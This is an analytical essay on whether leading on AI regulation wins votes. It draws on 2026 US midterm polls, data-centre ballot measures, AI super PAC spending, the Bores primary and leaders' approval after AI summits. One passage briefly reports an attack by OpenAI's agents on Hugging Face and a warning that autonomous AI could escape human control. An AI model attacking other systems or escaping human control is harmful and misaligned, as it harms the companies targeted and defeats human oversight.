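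*Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes a broad coalition that agreed in opposing Trump but split over which issues matter most. That makes the result harder to explain by any one issue. Even Reason, which called the midterms a data centre election, thought it "silly" to credit margins that large to a single issue.

### What the two figures would mean in votes

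The earlier invented case set K, the share who know what the leader did and give credit for it, at 30%, and N, the net share of those people whom it wins over, at 20%. With the two survey results as W, the formula gives:

56% × 30% × 20% = 3.4 percentage points

1% × 30% × 20% = 0.06 percentage points

A gain of 3.4 points would decide many elections, while a gain of 0.06 points would decide almost none. Using AP-NORC's 35%, the gain would be 2.1 points. Using NBC's 3%, it would be 0.18 points.

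None of these figures is a forecast, because K and N are made up. There is also no reason to think they are the same for both groups. People who put AI above everything else probably follow what politicians do about it and might well switch sides over it. People who merely agree that data centres were a major factor are likely to know less and to have other reasons for their vote. If K were 60% and N 40% for the 1%, and K were 10% and N 2% for the other 55%, the total gain would be about 0.35 points. Those numbers are invented too, but I find a result between the extremes, and closer to the low one, more plausible than either extreme.

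The CBS story shows why a "major factor" can leave a vote unchanged. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. CBS News nevertheless concludes that the opposition helped Democrats, because most voters who opposed data centres backed them. That majority doesn't show that the opposition had an effect. Suppose 75 of every 100 voters oppose data centres, and Democrats win 52% of the opponents and 52% of everyone else. Then most opponents, 39 of the 75, vote Democratic even if data centres have changed nobody's vote. To show an effect, a survey would have to find that opponents moved toward the Democrats more than similar voters who did not mind data centres.

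Cygnal's 1%, by contrast, may understate AI's influence, because it leaves out any voters who put prices first but used AI to choose between two candidates they liked equally. But it does put a ceiling on what a leader could gain from single-issue voters. Even if everyone in that 1% had heard of the leader's AI law and switched sides because of it, the leader would gain one point.

### Jobs, bills and neighbourhoods

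A populist reading of the midterms holds that voters care a good deal about AI, but mostly about how it affects their work, their bills and the place where they live. It sees a conflict between ordinary people and the billionaires who own the technology. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) presents the results as a revolt against "tech oligarchs" and quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, who thinks people now judge data centres from the experience of living near them. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and affordability, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). He also wanted a ban on superintelligence, so a politician can make the populist case and the safety case together.

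Voters turned against data centres unusually quickly. In March 2025, 65% supported building them across the United States and 14% were opposed, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. By April 2026, support had fallen to roughly 36% and opposition had risen to 53%. The change came as large projects appeared around the country and local governments held hearings on them. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg polls showing opposition rising from 49% early in 2026 to 61% that summer. On election day, according to Mansoor, about three-quarters of voters told NBC they opposed data centres in their communities.

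Fears about what AI models might do had been in the news for years without producing anything like this. Tamilla Triantoro, a business analytics professor at Quinnipiac, told EconoTimes that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Like Mayhew's dam, a data centre stands in one place, everyone nearby can see it, and an identifiable official approved it, but the approval may bring that official blame rather than credit. A governor who blocks one can expect residents to notice, which raises K as well as W.

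Researchers disagree about what people object to about data centres. Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, says anger about data centres was a proxy for anger about utility bills. It cites a post-election Hart Research survey in battleground districts, where voters blamed AI data centres for worsening energy prices more than they blamed oil and gas companies or Trump (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). But Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* cites a poll in which only 38% thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, though just 6% thought they were mostly good. Harvard's Salata Institute concluded from an April poll that many Americans worry less about power bills than about how a data centre would affect community life (*On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity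 prices*, 2026).

Electricity bills are less prominent when people answer in their own words. In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts report that 65% of the 1,000 adults they surveyed in August opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52% of Republicans. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned environmental damage, such as the draining of water supplies, and 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise. A leader who made technology companies pay for their own electricity would therefore address only some of the complaints.

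Voters also seem to have come to prefer Democrats on AI data centres. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue by election day in Hart's survey, and Climate Power said that neither party had led in August. According to the group, campaigns and their allies spent $311 million on advertisements mentioning AI data centres, of which Democrats paid for $234 million. A lead that grew in three months of heavy advertising may fade just as quickly, and the survey's sponsor wants Democrats to keep campaigning on the subject. No party has shown a comparable gain on AI safety.

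The organisations with the strongest interest in AI policy did not trust the issue to move votes. Curi reports that two rival AI groups, Public First and Leading the Future, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races through affiliated super PACs, but their television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. Opposition to data centres was the most popular part of the issue, yet just before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centres were performing poorly, according to Reason.

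### Forty-one local votes

On election day, voters in dozens of communities, mostly in Ohio and Illinois, also voted on 41 measures about data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centres and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions.

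Ballot measures are the best evidence that opposition to data centres is real, because people were making law rather than answering a pollster. But they are poor evidence of how much the issue matters when people choose candidates. Everyone who votes on such a measure is voting on data centres, so W is 100% by design. A Republican can vote to keep a data centre out of town and, on the same ballot, vote for a Republican senator who supports data centres.

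The communities were not typical either. A town usually votes on data centres because somebody wants to build one there or residents fear that somebody will, so its voters probably care more about the issue than the average voter does. The measures also varied widely. One in Maine imposed a 180-day moratorium, while the 41 that Talking Points Memo counts include a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. All of them dealt with land and buildings, not with what AI models can do.

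The votes may still reflect some of the wider unease about AI. Persily thought that general anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centres, and Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls them "a convenient proxy for major debates regarding the future". In Buchanan's focus groups, participants described data centres as "soulless" places where "nobody actually works", and some wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Researchers could separate the two explanations by describing a proposed building with the same noise, water use and power demand to different people as an AI data centre, an ordinary data centre or a factory. Any difference in opposition would come from what people think of AI.

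### What an experiment shows about jobs

Worries about work are less visible than a building but probably affect more people. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Michigan and Texas, told the Newsweek panel that young union members in Michigan feared for careers they had just begun. Some were thinking about the debt they would take on to learn skills that AI might make worthless. When asked what politicians could offer them, Mamo admitted there was no robust set of answers yet.

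In an experiment within the survey of 11 advanced economies that Sacchi and Buzzelli describe, respondents received different accounts of what happens when firms adopt AI and said how strictly governments should regulate AI in the workplace. They wanted the strictest rules when told that workers lost jobs and firms made no extra profit. Demand for strict rules fell sharply when they were told that the technology created jobs as well as destroying them. People on the left wanted tighter rules than people on the right, but the account of what happened to jobs mattered more than ideology, and it affected supporters of the radical right as much as anyone.

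This supports the populists on jobs but fits less well with their emphasis on billionaires. People were harshest when the job losses brought no gain to anybody. If they were motivated mainly by resentment of corporate profit, they should have been harshest when firms got rich by sacking workers. They seem instead to have been judging whether the job losses were worth it. A leader might win more support by showing where new jobs will come from than by attacking the companies.

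The experiment did not make people choose between protecting jobs and preventing a loss of control over AI, so it cannot rank the two.

### Fear of losing control after September 2026

The case for AI safety as a vote-winner rests partly on the events of September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that increasingly independent AI systems could escape meaningful human control. Sacchi and Buzzelli note that an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already made this seem less remote. Amodei then argued that companies should deliberately pace the development of frontier AI, and Altman and Musk called for stronger safeguards. Voters who had heard such warnings from academics and campaigners were now hearing them from the heads of AI companies.

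YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported in the week of the warnings that the public, at least in Britain, had become more worried. But people worried about AI's "impact" may be thinking of jobs, fake videos or cheating in schools. In the United States, Mousicos (2026) reported on 30 October in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That is a lot of opposition to something that does not yet exist, but a single poll cannot show how much of it was new.

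The timing is also a reason not to credit the events of September too much. Blue Rose found AI rising faster than any other issue by June, well before Coxon resigned, so something else had started the rise. The surveys that found 35%, 3% and 1% all came after the warnings. If fear of losing control had greatly changed voters' priorities, AI should have done better in at least the one-choice polls. However, campaigns had only eight weeks between the resignation and election day, and had made most of their advertising plans before Coxon resigned. The surest way to measure the effect would be to ask the same people before and after such an event whether loss of control affects their vote, with jobs and data centres as separate answers.

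Mamo said voters felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", rather than angry about any one thing AI had done. They meant control over their own lives, whereas safety researchers who speak of losing control mean that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A speech about keeping humans in control of AI can appeal to both groups, which may be why politicians like the phrase, but a law on testing frontier models addresses only the researchers' concern.

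The two sets of concerns could also converge if unsafe AI begins to disrupt daily life. By late November, The Economist/YouGov was asking Americans whether a cyberattack had caused recent air traffic outages, whether recent technology failures were related and how much they worried about cyberattacks. People stuck in an airport or waiting for a benefit payment can want AI systems under control without understanding superintelligence. If voters come to blame such failures on AI, they will see unsafe AI as a cause of the kind of visible, local harm that made data centres an issue.

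### How far this carries to Britain and Germany

Britain has no figure comparable to the American 56%. Its general election exit poll records how people voted but not why, and the last general election was in July 2024. YouGov's September article measures how worried people are about AI, not how important they consider it as an issue.

Britain's regular issue trackers are closer to what a prime minister needs, but their results also depend on question format. YouGov asks people to choose up to three issues from a list, so AI can register only if it is listed. Ipsos asks an open question and then invites people to add other issues. A voter who is most concerned about the health service but also afraid of AI could mention both to Ipsos, whereas Cygnal allows only one choice, so the Ipsos format can capture more concern about AI. A rise from 1% to 5% in the Ipsos series would mean more to Burnham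 than another poll in which 80% of Britons favour a regulator, because respondents would have raised AI unprompted.

Germany's Politbarometer, a long-running survey for the broadcaster ZDF, likewise lets people name the country's problems in their own words and records up to two. Its results would be fairly easy to compare with Ipsos's, but harder to compare with those of an American exit poll. The influence of a small group of voters also depends on the electoral system. A German party normally needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament, so 1% of voters could not get an AI party in. In a close British constituency or American state, the same 1% could decide who wins.

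Data centres may also matter less to national leaders than you would expect from the American figures. Councils and state governments decide many of the disputes over where to build them, while presidents and prime ministers deal with frontier AI companies and foreign governments. National leaders are therefore often trying to be first on a different part of AI from the one voters feel most strongly about. Burnham can propose international checks on AI developers, but voters worried about a noisy data centre or a lost job would have little reason to connect that proposal with their own problem.

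## How candidates who led on AI regulation fared in the 2026 US elections

No national leader appears to have faced an election in which AI safety was a main issue. Sunak faced one eight months after hosting the Bletchley summit, but the main issues were the cost of living, the health service and immigration. South Koreans elected a president five months after their parliament passed a broad AI law, but the previous president's attempt to impose martial law dominated the campaign. On the morning of the US midterms, Curi called them "the first test of voter sentiment on the AI race".

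The candidates in those midterms are therefore the closest available comparison to presidents and prime ministers, though not a very close one. Most were running for Congress. Some had written a state AI law, but none had a summit or treaty to their credit. Voters also know less about a House candidate than about a head of government, so they rely more on the party label.

### New York's 12th district

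The clearest test was the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 for New York's 12th district, the Manhattan seat that Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up. Democrats win the district so easily that their primary effectively chooses its member of Congress. Since all the candidates were Democrats, neither party loyalty nor the national swing in November can explain the result.

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, made AI regulation the centre of his campaign. According to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, no other candidate in the country pushed the subject as hard. Bores promised to tax companies' use of AI, protect children from its harms and make large developers be open about their safety testing.

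Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light regulation and one national AI standard, pledged in November 2025 to keep Bores out of Congress and spent about $8 million against him. Super PACs that want stricter rules spent about $19 million on his side, by Rogelberg's count. Public First supplied most of that, with estimates of its share ranging from $12 million to $15 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in federal records that Leading the Future and Public First spent a combined $21.3 million, which puts Public First's share at about $13 million. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, put $10 million behind another assembly member, Micah Lasher. Outside spending passed $40 million, and *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) calls the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

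Lasher won with 39% of the vote, Bores came second, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, was a distant third. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI rules, put the gap between Lasher and Bores at a few thousand votes.

The published polls measured support for the candidates, but not how much AI affected it. In mid-May, Emerson College Polling had Lasher at 22% and Bores at 20% among 425 likely primary voters, with 32% undecided. Two weeks later, a poll for AARP (2026), the organisation for older Americans, had Lasher ahead by 32% to 21%, but it covered only Democrats aged 50 and over. When AARP asked them which of eleven issues mattered most to their vote, almost half chose threats to democracy. AI was not on the list, so voters who supported Bores because of the RAISE Act could not choose it.

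### Why Bores's defeat is hard to interpret

Campaigners for regulation say that the attacks backfired. Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Public Policy Polling (2026) found that by the end of February, 27% of likely primary voters had recently seen, heard or read a lot about Bores, and only 18% had come across nothing about him. Few state legislators are that well known. But $19 million of friendly advertising would make almost any candidate familiar, and voters may also have sympathised with someone billionaires were trying to punish. Any of these causes, or AI policy, could explain Bores's rise.

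Early in the race, when the super PACs had spent only $2.55 million between them, they did not know whether their advertisements were working. Each side gave a reporter a poll suggesting that its own were, but the two polls had starkly different results, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

A bigger obstacle is that Lasher agreed with Bores on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, promised to pursue the same AI agenda in Congress, and went further than Bores by supporting a moratorium on new data centres. Governor Hochul, who had signed the act, endorsed Lasher over Bores, its main sponsor. A Manhattan Democrat who cared only about AI safety could reasonably have voted for either candidate. In the formula for votes, W (how many voters weigh the issue) and K (how many of them credit the candidate) may both have been unusually high in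 this district, but N (the net share won over) was probably small because Lasher offered nearly the same AI policies.

The rivals had converged on AI regulation, so voters had no reason to choose between them on that issue. The race is therefore weaker evidence of whether voters like AI regulation than of whether they reward the politician who did most to bring it about. Voters may have rewarded that politician a little, but not enough to outweigh Lasher's other strengths, which included Nadler's endorsement.

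Rivals also attacked Bores over the support he received. Because Anthropic backed Public First, Schlossberg accused Bores in a debate of being "in the pocket of big tech", and Lasher claimed he could better regulate AI because no big AI company was helping him. A leader who passes an AI law with one company's support could face the same accusation, even from an opponent who wants the same law.

Public First's Brad Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Before the vote, Carson had advised against reading too much into the result. Bores's campaign showed that a candidate known mainly for AI regulation can nearly win a Democratic primary in Manhattan with a great deal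 of money, but it didn't show that the issue wins elections.

### Other sponsors of AI laws

Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier AI bills, won the state's 11th congressional district in November. The district, in San Francisco, is safely Democratic, and Wiener was a prominent state senator with a long record on housing, so voters had many reasons besides AI to support him. Still, the win shows that a politician can fight large technology companies over AI and get elected in the city where many of them are based.

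Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado's 8th district is more interesting because the seat was competitive. The Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, had won it in 2024 by less than one percentage point. Rutinel had sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill, which Colorado later replaced before it took effect. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent $977,000 helping Rutinel in the primary, and that Public First spent $600,000 against Evans. Rutinel won despite having worked on a law that was replaced, but a Democrat with no record on AI would probably also have won such a close seat in 2026.

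Republican primaries in Utah avoid this difficulty, since both candidates belong to the same party. Axios reports that the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. Fiefia instead attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and won a race for the state Senate. In a congressional primary, Karianne Lisonbee tried to make a huge proposed data centre the central issue against Representative Blake Moore, and lost. Moore had not opposed the project, asking only that local people have a say over water and other resources. These are two races in one state, with many local differences between them, but they suggest that a Republican can survive defying the party leadership on AI, and that opposing data centres does not guarantee a win even when voters dislike them.

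### The governors

Governors resemble national leaders more than legislators do, because they sign laws and run governments. The two who took the largest risks on AI, Newsom and Polis, were finishing their second terms in 2026, and term limits barred them from seeking re-election.

Hochul and Pritzker were eligible to run again, but their races could not have been a good test of whether leading on AI regulation wins votes. New York and Illinois are strongly Democratic, and the party had an exceptional year. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) lists five governorships that the party captured, including Texas and Iowa. A Democratic governor in New York or Illinois was likely to win re-election with or without an AI law. The main duties in both governors' laws also begin only after the election, so voters could judge the decision to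 sign them but not the results.

Pollsters had encouraged Hochul to expect a reward. Matthew Shelter's firm surveyed New Yorkers while the RAISE Act awaited a decision and found 84% in favour and 8% against. Shelter (2025), in *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul’s Approval Surges*, called this "a political opportunity". Hochul's approval rose six months before she signed the act, so signing it cannot have caused the rise.

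A fairer test would compare each governor's vote with the votes for other Democrats on the same ballot, such as the candidates for attorney general and comptroller, and then compare that gap with the one in 2022. The national swing affects all of them, so it would largely cancel out. If a governor's lead over the other Democrats grew, the reason might still be taxes or crime, so researchers would need to ask voters whether they knew about the AI law.

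### What the super PACs spent

Two trackers give different totals for the AI money that went into the elections. *Tech Influence Watch*, run by the technology writer Molly White, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by election day. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, reports that $50.2 million of this helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, cites another tracker's total of $72.3 million as of 6 November. The later total is smaller, presumably because the trackers include different committees. Reports covering the last weeks of the campaign were due on 3 December, so both figures are provisional.

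Gage's breakdown is more useful for judging who was trying to influence whom. Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million, with funding from part of the AI industry, and groups that want light regulation spent $27.9 million. The common view that the industry far outspends its critics is therefore wrong for 2026, at least for spending on federal candidates.

Leading the Future's money came mainly from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, who together gave another $25 million. Public First's money came largely from people who work on frontier AI and want rules for it, including Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million but, according to Sledge, does not allow it to spend the company's donations on elections.

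Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to punish politicians they considered too close to the AI industry. Gage reports that all eleven of their general election targets lost, but this counts Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because he was on both lists. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. His defeat needs closer study because it is the only one that a national swing to the Democrats cannot explain.

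By August, more than $20 million had also gone into state elections, mostly from Meta and Google (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). In a library of more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs, most did not discuss AI. In the Illinois primaries in March, AI and crypto groups seldom mentioned their own industries and mostly promised to stand up to Trump (Fortune, 2026). Such campaigns can show whether money wins elections, but not how voters respond to a position on AI, because voters don't hear about one.

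### Why win rates mislead

A political committee can raise its win rate by backing favourites. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

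Results for candidates backed by AI donors follow the same pattern. Citation Needed's *Elections* page lists 20 candidates who took contributions directly from AI companies and executives but drew no super PAC spending. Eleven were running in November in seats that the Cook Political Report rated solid or likely for their own party, and all eleven won. Three others, whose races were close or leaned to the other party, all lost. (The remaining six lost primaries, withdrew or were still waiting for a result.) A donor could truthfully advertise eleven wins out of fourteen, or 79%, even if the donations changed no results.

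The AI super PACs mostly avoided the races where their money could have mattered. Just before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The group was probably buying goodwill from candidates who would have won anyway.

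### Party against position on AI

The general election results become clearer if one sorts the candidates by party as well as by who supported them. Gage names thirteen candidates of the two big networks, leaving out those whom Leading the Future backed in safe seats:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (stricter rules) | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
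| Leading the Future (lighter rules) | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |

A candidate's party predicts twelve of the thirteen results. The exception is Pete Ricketts, the Republican senator from Nebraska, who beat an independent rather than a Democrat. The network helping a candidate is a much weaker predictor on its own, since Public First's candidates won five races and lost four.

Florida's 25th district is the most direct example, because the networks backed opposing candidates there. Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won by 51.5% to 46.4%. If voters had mainly rewarded supporters of AI regulation, Singer should have had the advantage.

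The 2026 election was a wave election, in which one party gains almost everywhere, making the effect of any single issue hard to see. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and at least seven in the Senate. Suppose a wave adds eight points to every Democrat and a good record on AI adds half a point. Nearly every Democrat in a close race would win, including those with good records on AI, and someone looking only at the winners could wrongly credit those records for the victories.

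The South Carolina Senate race is the strongest case that AI itself mattered. The Republican, Darline Graham, received more AI money than any other candidate in a competitive general election, between $3.2 million and $4.8 million depending on the count. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, turned this into an insult, "Data Center Darline", and won 51.1% to 46.7% in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. But Democrats also took Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, so something much larger than AI was moving voters. The nickname also linked Graham to electricity bills and to Trump, as well as to technology.

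### Candidates who said similar things

Voters can reward a position on AI only if the candidates differ on it, and often they did not. Tech Oversight found advertising about technology companies in 136 races. Democratic campaigns ran it in 125 of them and Republican campaigns in 28, so both sides must have run it in 17. Those 17 include 7 of the 19 governors' races, the contests most like a national leader's.

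The count also covers more than AI. Tech Oversight searched for terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "AI safety", so the count would include an advertisement about children's use of social media but might miss one about bioweapons. Estimates of spending also vary widely. Tech Oversight mentions $60 million for advertisements about technology and AI, but Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) gives $140 million for Democratic advertising against data centres alone.

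Candidates who ran these advertisements are hard to compare with those who did not, because hardly any close statewide races lacked them. The advertisements appeared in every governor's race that the Cook Political Report rated a toss-up and in 86% of toss-up Senate races. Campaigns in safe seats would make a poor comparison group because they have less money, weaker opponents and less reason to advertise.

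### The Newsweek scorecard

Newsweek produced the most quotable evidence that supporting AI loses votes. Before the election, it scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), using their votes and public statements on safety, regulation, national security, data centres, and jobs and the economy. The day after the election, it reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. It concluded that the lawmakers keenest on AI were the most likely to lose.

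The figure cannot support that conclusion without another one, which is the share of all House Republicans who were boosters. Newsweek's article does not give it. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that 200 House Republicans were defending their seats:

| Boosters among the 200 | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 174 (87%) | 13 of 174, or 7.5% | 2 of 26, or 7.7% |
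| 100 (50%) | 13 of 100, or 13% | 2 of 100, or 2% |

Newsweek's "13 of 15" would be true in both rows. In the first, boosters lost slightly less often than their colleagues, and being a booster made no visible difference. In the second, boosters lost more than six times as often as their colleagues.

The published averages do not settle which row is more accurate. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97. A Republican average that far above the middle of the scale suggests that boosters were common in the party, but data centres were only one of five subjects, and the parties were close on the other four. The scorecard is therefore also a weak guide to AI safety, since a Republican could lose votes over a data centre while holding much the same views on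 safety as the Democrat who won.

Even the second row would not prove that supporting AI cost anyone a seat. Boosters might have represented more marginal districts, where any Republican was at risk of losing. Newsweek's Senate figures don't help, because they cover only five people and the article wrongly gives two of five as 60%. The House count was also made before many close races had results.

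### A comparison that would work

No published analysis appears to have compared boosters with sceptics in similar districts, although the data exist. A researcher could use Newsweek's scores for House Republicans to pair boosters with sceptics whose districts voted alike in 2024, then check whether the boosters lost more of their vote share by 2026. The wave hit both members of each pair, so the comparison would remove most of its effect. Using the separate scores for data centres and safety could show which of the two issues voters punished boosters for.

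Small effects would still be hard to find. Suppose that the change in vote share varies from district to district with a standard deviation of 5 points, for all sorts of local reasons, and that the study compares 100 boosters with 100 sceptics. The uncertainty (the standard error) in the difference between the two groups' averages is then

5 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.7 points

Researchers usually take a difference seriously only if it is at least about twice its standard error, which here means about 1.4 points. The earlier illustration of how 56% and 1% might combine produced a gain of about 0.35 points, a quarter of that. Detecting a gain that small would take sixteen times as many members, or about 3,200, and the House has 435. So if AI policy moves votes by less than a point, the effect won't be detectable in one year's House results. A null result would rule out a large effect, but not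 a smaller one that could decide a very close election.

Primaries offer another way to study whether leading on AI regulation wins votes, because they remove party as a factor. Elections in quieter years would also help. The best test would be an experiment in which a campaign sends its message about AI to randomly chosen neighbourhoods and compares how they vote with how other neighbourhoods vote. Campaigns sometimes run such tests privately, and the AI super PACs could have paid for dozens of them with what they spent in Manhattan.

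### Whether the money frightens politicians anyway

A super PAC can be useful to its donors even when it loses elections. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that these groups are partly signaling to other politicians that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Regardless of who won the seat, the $8 million was well spent if a hundred legislators drop their bills after seeing what happened to Bores.

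Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, spent about $40 million in the 2024 Ohio Senate race and took credit when the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, lost. Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. White thinks members of Congress now have much less reason to fear this kind of spending.

Some Democrats seem to have feared AI money in the first half of 2026. On the day of the primary, Gizmodo reported on an op-ed in which Bores wrote that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject of AI. Bores had an interest in saying so, but the Financial Times had already described similar advice from party strategists.

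The fear seems to have faded quickly. Within days of the primary, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested the group might have done better to support Bores, since Lasher's data centre moratorium could hurt the industry more. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future, which said that 2028 would "show who actually cares", finished the cycle with more than $20 million unspent.

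By the autumn, industry money was not stopping candidates from criticising technology companies. It is less clear whether it still discourages them from writing frontier AI laws, because criticising data centres is popular and carries little political risk. The Illinois House passed its frontier AI bill unanimously while Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars to spend, which suggests legislators were not intimidated. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that bill, so legislators could vote for it without defying the largest developers. In New York, Hochul signed the RAISE Act a month after the group had targeted its sponsor as a warning to others, but only after weakening it to match California's law. The threat of industry spending may affect how much politicians ask of companies more than whether they act.

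Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decided not to introduce. One could still look for it by comparing how many frontier AI bills legislators in close and safe seats introduced before and after Leading the Future launched in August 2025. If its spending deterred legislators, those in close seats should have held back more than those in safe seats, and they should have begun to catch up after November 2026.

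Presidents and prime ministers have less to fear from this kind of spending than Bores did. A presidential campaign and its allies can raise more than $1 billion, so $8 million of hostile advertising would make little difference. British law caps what parties and outside groups may spend on a general election. A company trying to pressure a prime minister is more likely to threaten to build its next laboratory in another country.

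## Whether leading on AI raises a leader's approval at home

Approval ratings partly make up for the lack of elections fought over AI safety. Pollsters measure approval of presidents and prime ministers every few weeks, even when no election is near, so ratings from just before and after a summit can show whether the public reacted. Ratings can also reflect the public's general impression of a leader's competence, which the formula for votes leaves out.

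The comparison has to stick to one pollster and one question. Approval is a judgment of how a leader does the job, while favourability is an opinion of the person, and plenty of people like a prime minister they think is doing badly. Chance also matters. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 points, and the change between two such polls has a larger one, because either poll may be off:

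√(3.1² + 3.1²) ≈ 4.4 points

If a summit raised a leader's approval by one or two points, two ordinary polls would not reliably detect it.

### Five leaders before and after

Burnham's figures below come from Ipsos' *Burnham bounce continues with public more favourable towards PM* (2026) and *Political Pulse* (2026). The figures for Yoon Suk Yeol, the South Korean president who co-hosted the Seoul summit, come from Gallup Korea.

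| Leader and AI moment | Measure | Before | After | Margin of error, each poll | Other events in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunak, Bletchley, November 2023 | – | – | – | – | Sacking of the home secretary; court ruling against the Rwanda asylum plan |
| Yoon, Seoul, May 2024 | Approval | 24% | 21% | ±3.1 | Veto of an inquiry into a marine's death; heavy election defeat in April |
| Macron, Paris, February 2025 | – | – | – | – | Budget fight in parliament; Trump's turn away from Ukraine |
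| Modi, Delhi, February 2026 | – | – | – | – | Annual budget; approaching state elections |
| Burnham, UN speech, September 2026 | Favourability | 40% | 41% | About ±3 | First months in office |

There are no matched approval figures for Sunak, Macron or Modi. Pollsters regularly measured approval ratings for all three, so a researcher with the full series could fill these gaps.

Polls taken before and after a summit are weak evidence of its effect on a leader's approval, because other events can change approval over the same period. Macron's popularity rose in French polls in March 2025, a few weeks after the Paris summit, but commentators attributed the rise to his response to Trump's change of policy on Ukraine. Anyone who compared only the January and March polls and credited the summit would probably be wrong.

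Yoon's three-point fall is also hard to attribute to the summit. On 21 May, the day the Seoul summit opened, Yoon vetoed a bill for a special inquiry into the death of a young marine, and the argument over it ran for weeks. By the end of the month, Yoon's approval was at a record low in Gallup Korea's series. The drop is smaller than 4.4 points, so it could be chance. If it was real, the veto is a much more likely cause than the summit. The figures rule out only a large gain from the summit that nothing else offset.

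### Sunak's summit and the 2024 election

Labour led the Conservatives by 15 to 20 points in polling averages before the Bletchley summit, and still did at the end of 2023. The summit did not noticeably help Sunak's party, though voting polls are only a rough guide to his own approval.

In *Voters don't share Rishi Sunak's easy-going approach to AI*, published in the New Statesman on the summit's second day, Hayward explained why leading on AI might not raise Sunak's approval. Hayward expected the cost of living and the economy to dominate the next year of politics. The article also cites a Survation poll in which 71% wanted technology companies to put quality and safety first even if it took longer, and only 12% wanted rapid innovation with risks. Sunak was promising not to rush to regulate, while Labour had that morning announced a tougher policy, which would require companies to report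 to a regulator before training models above a certain capability.

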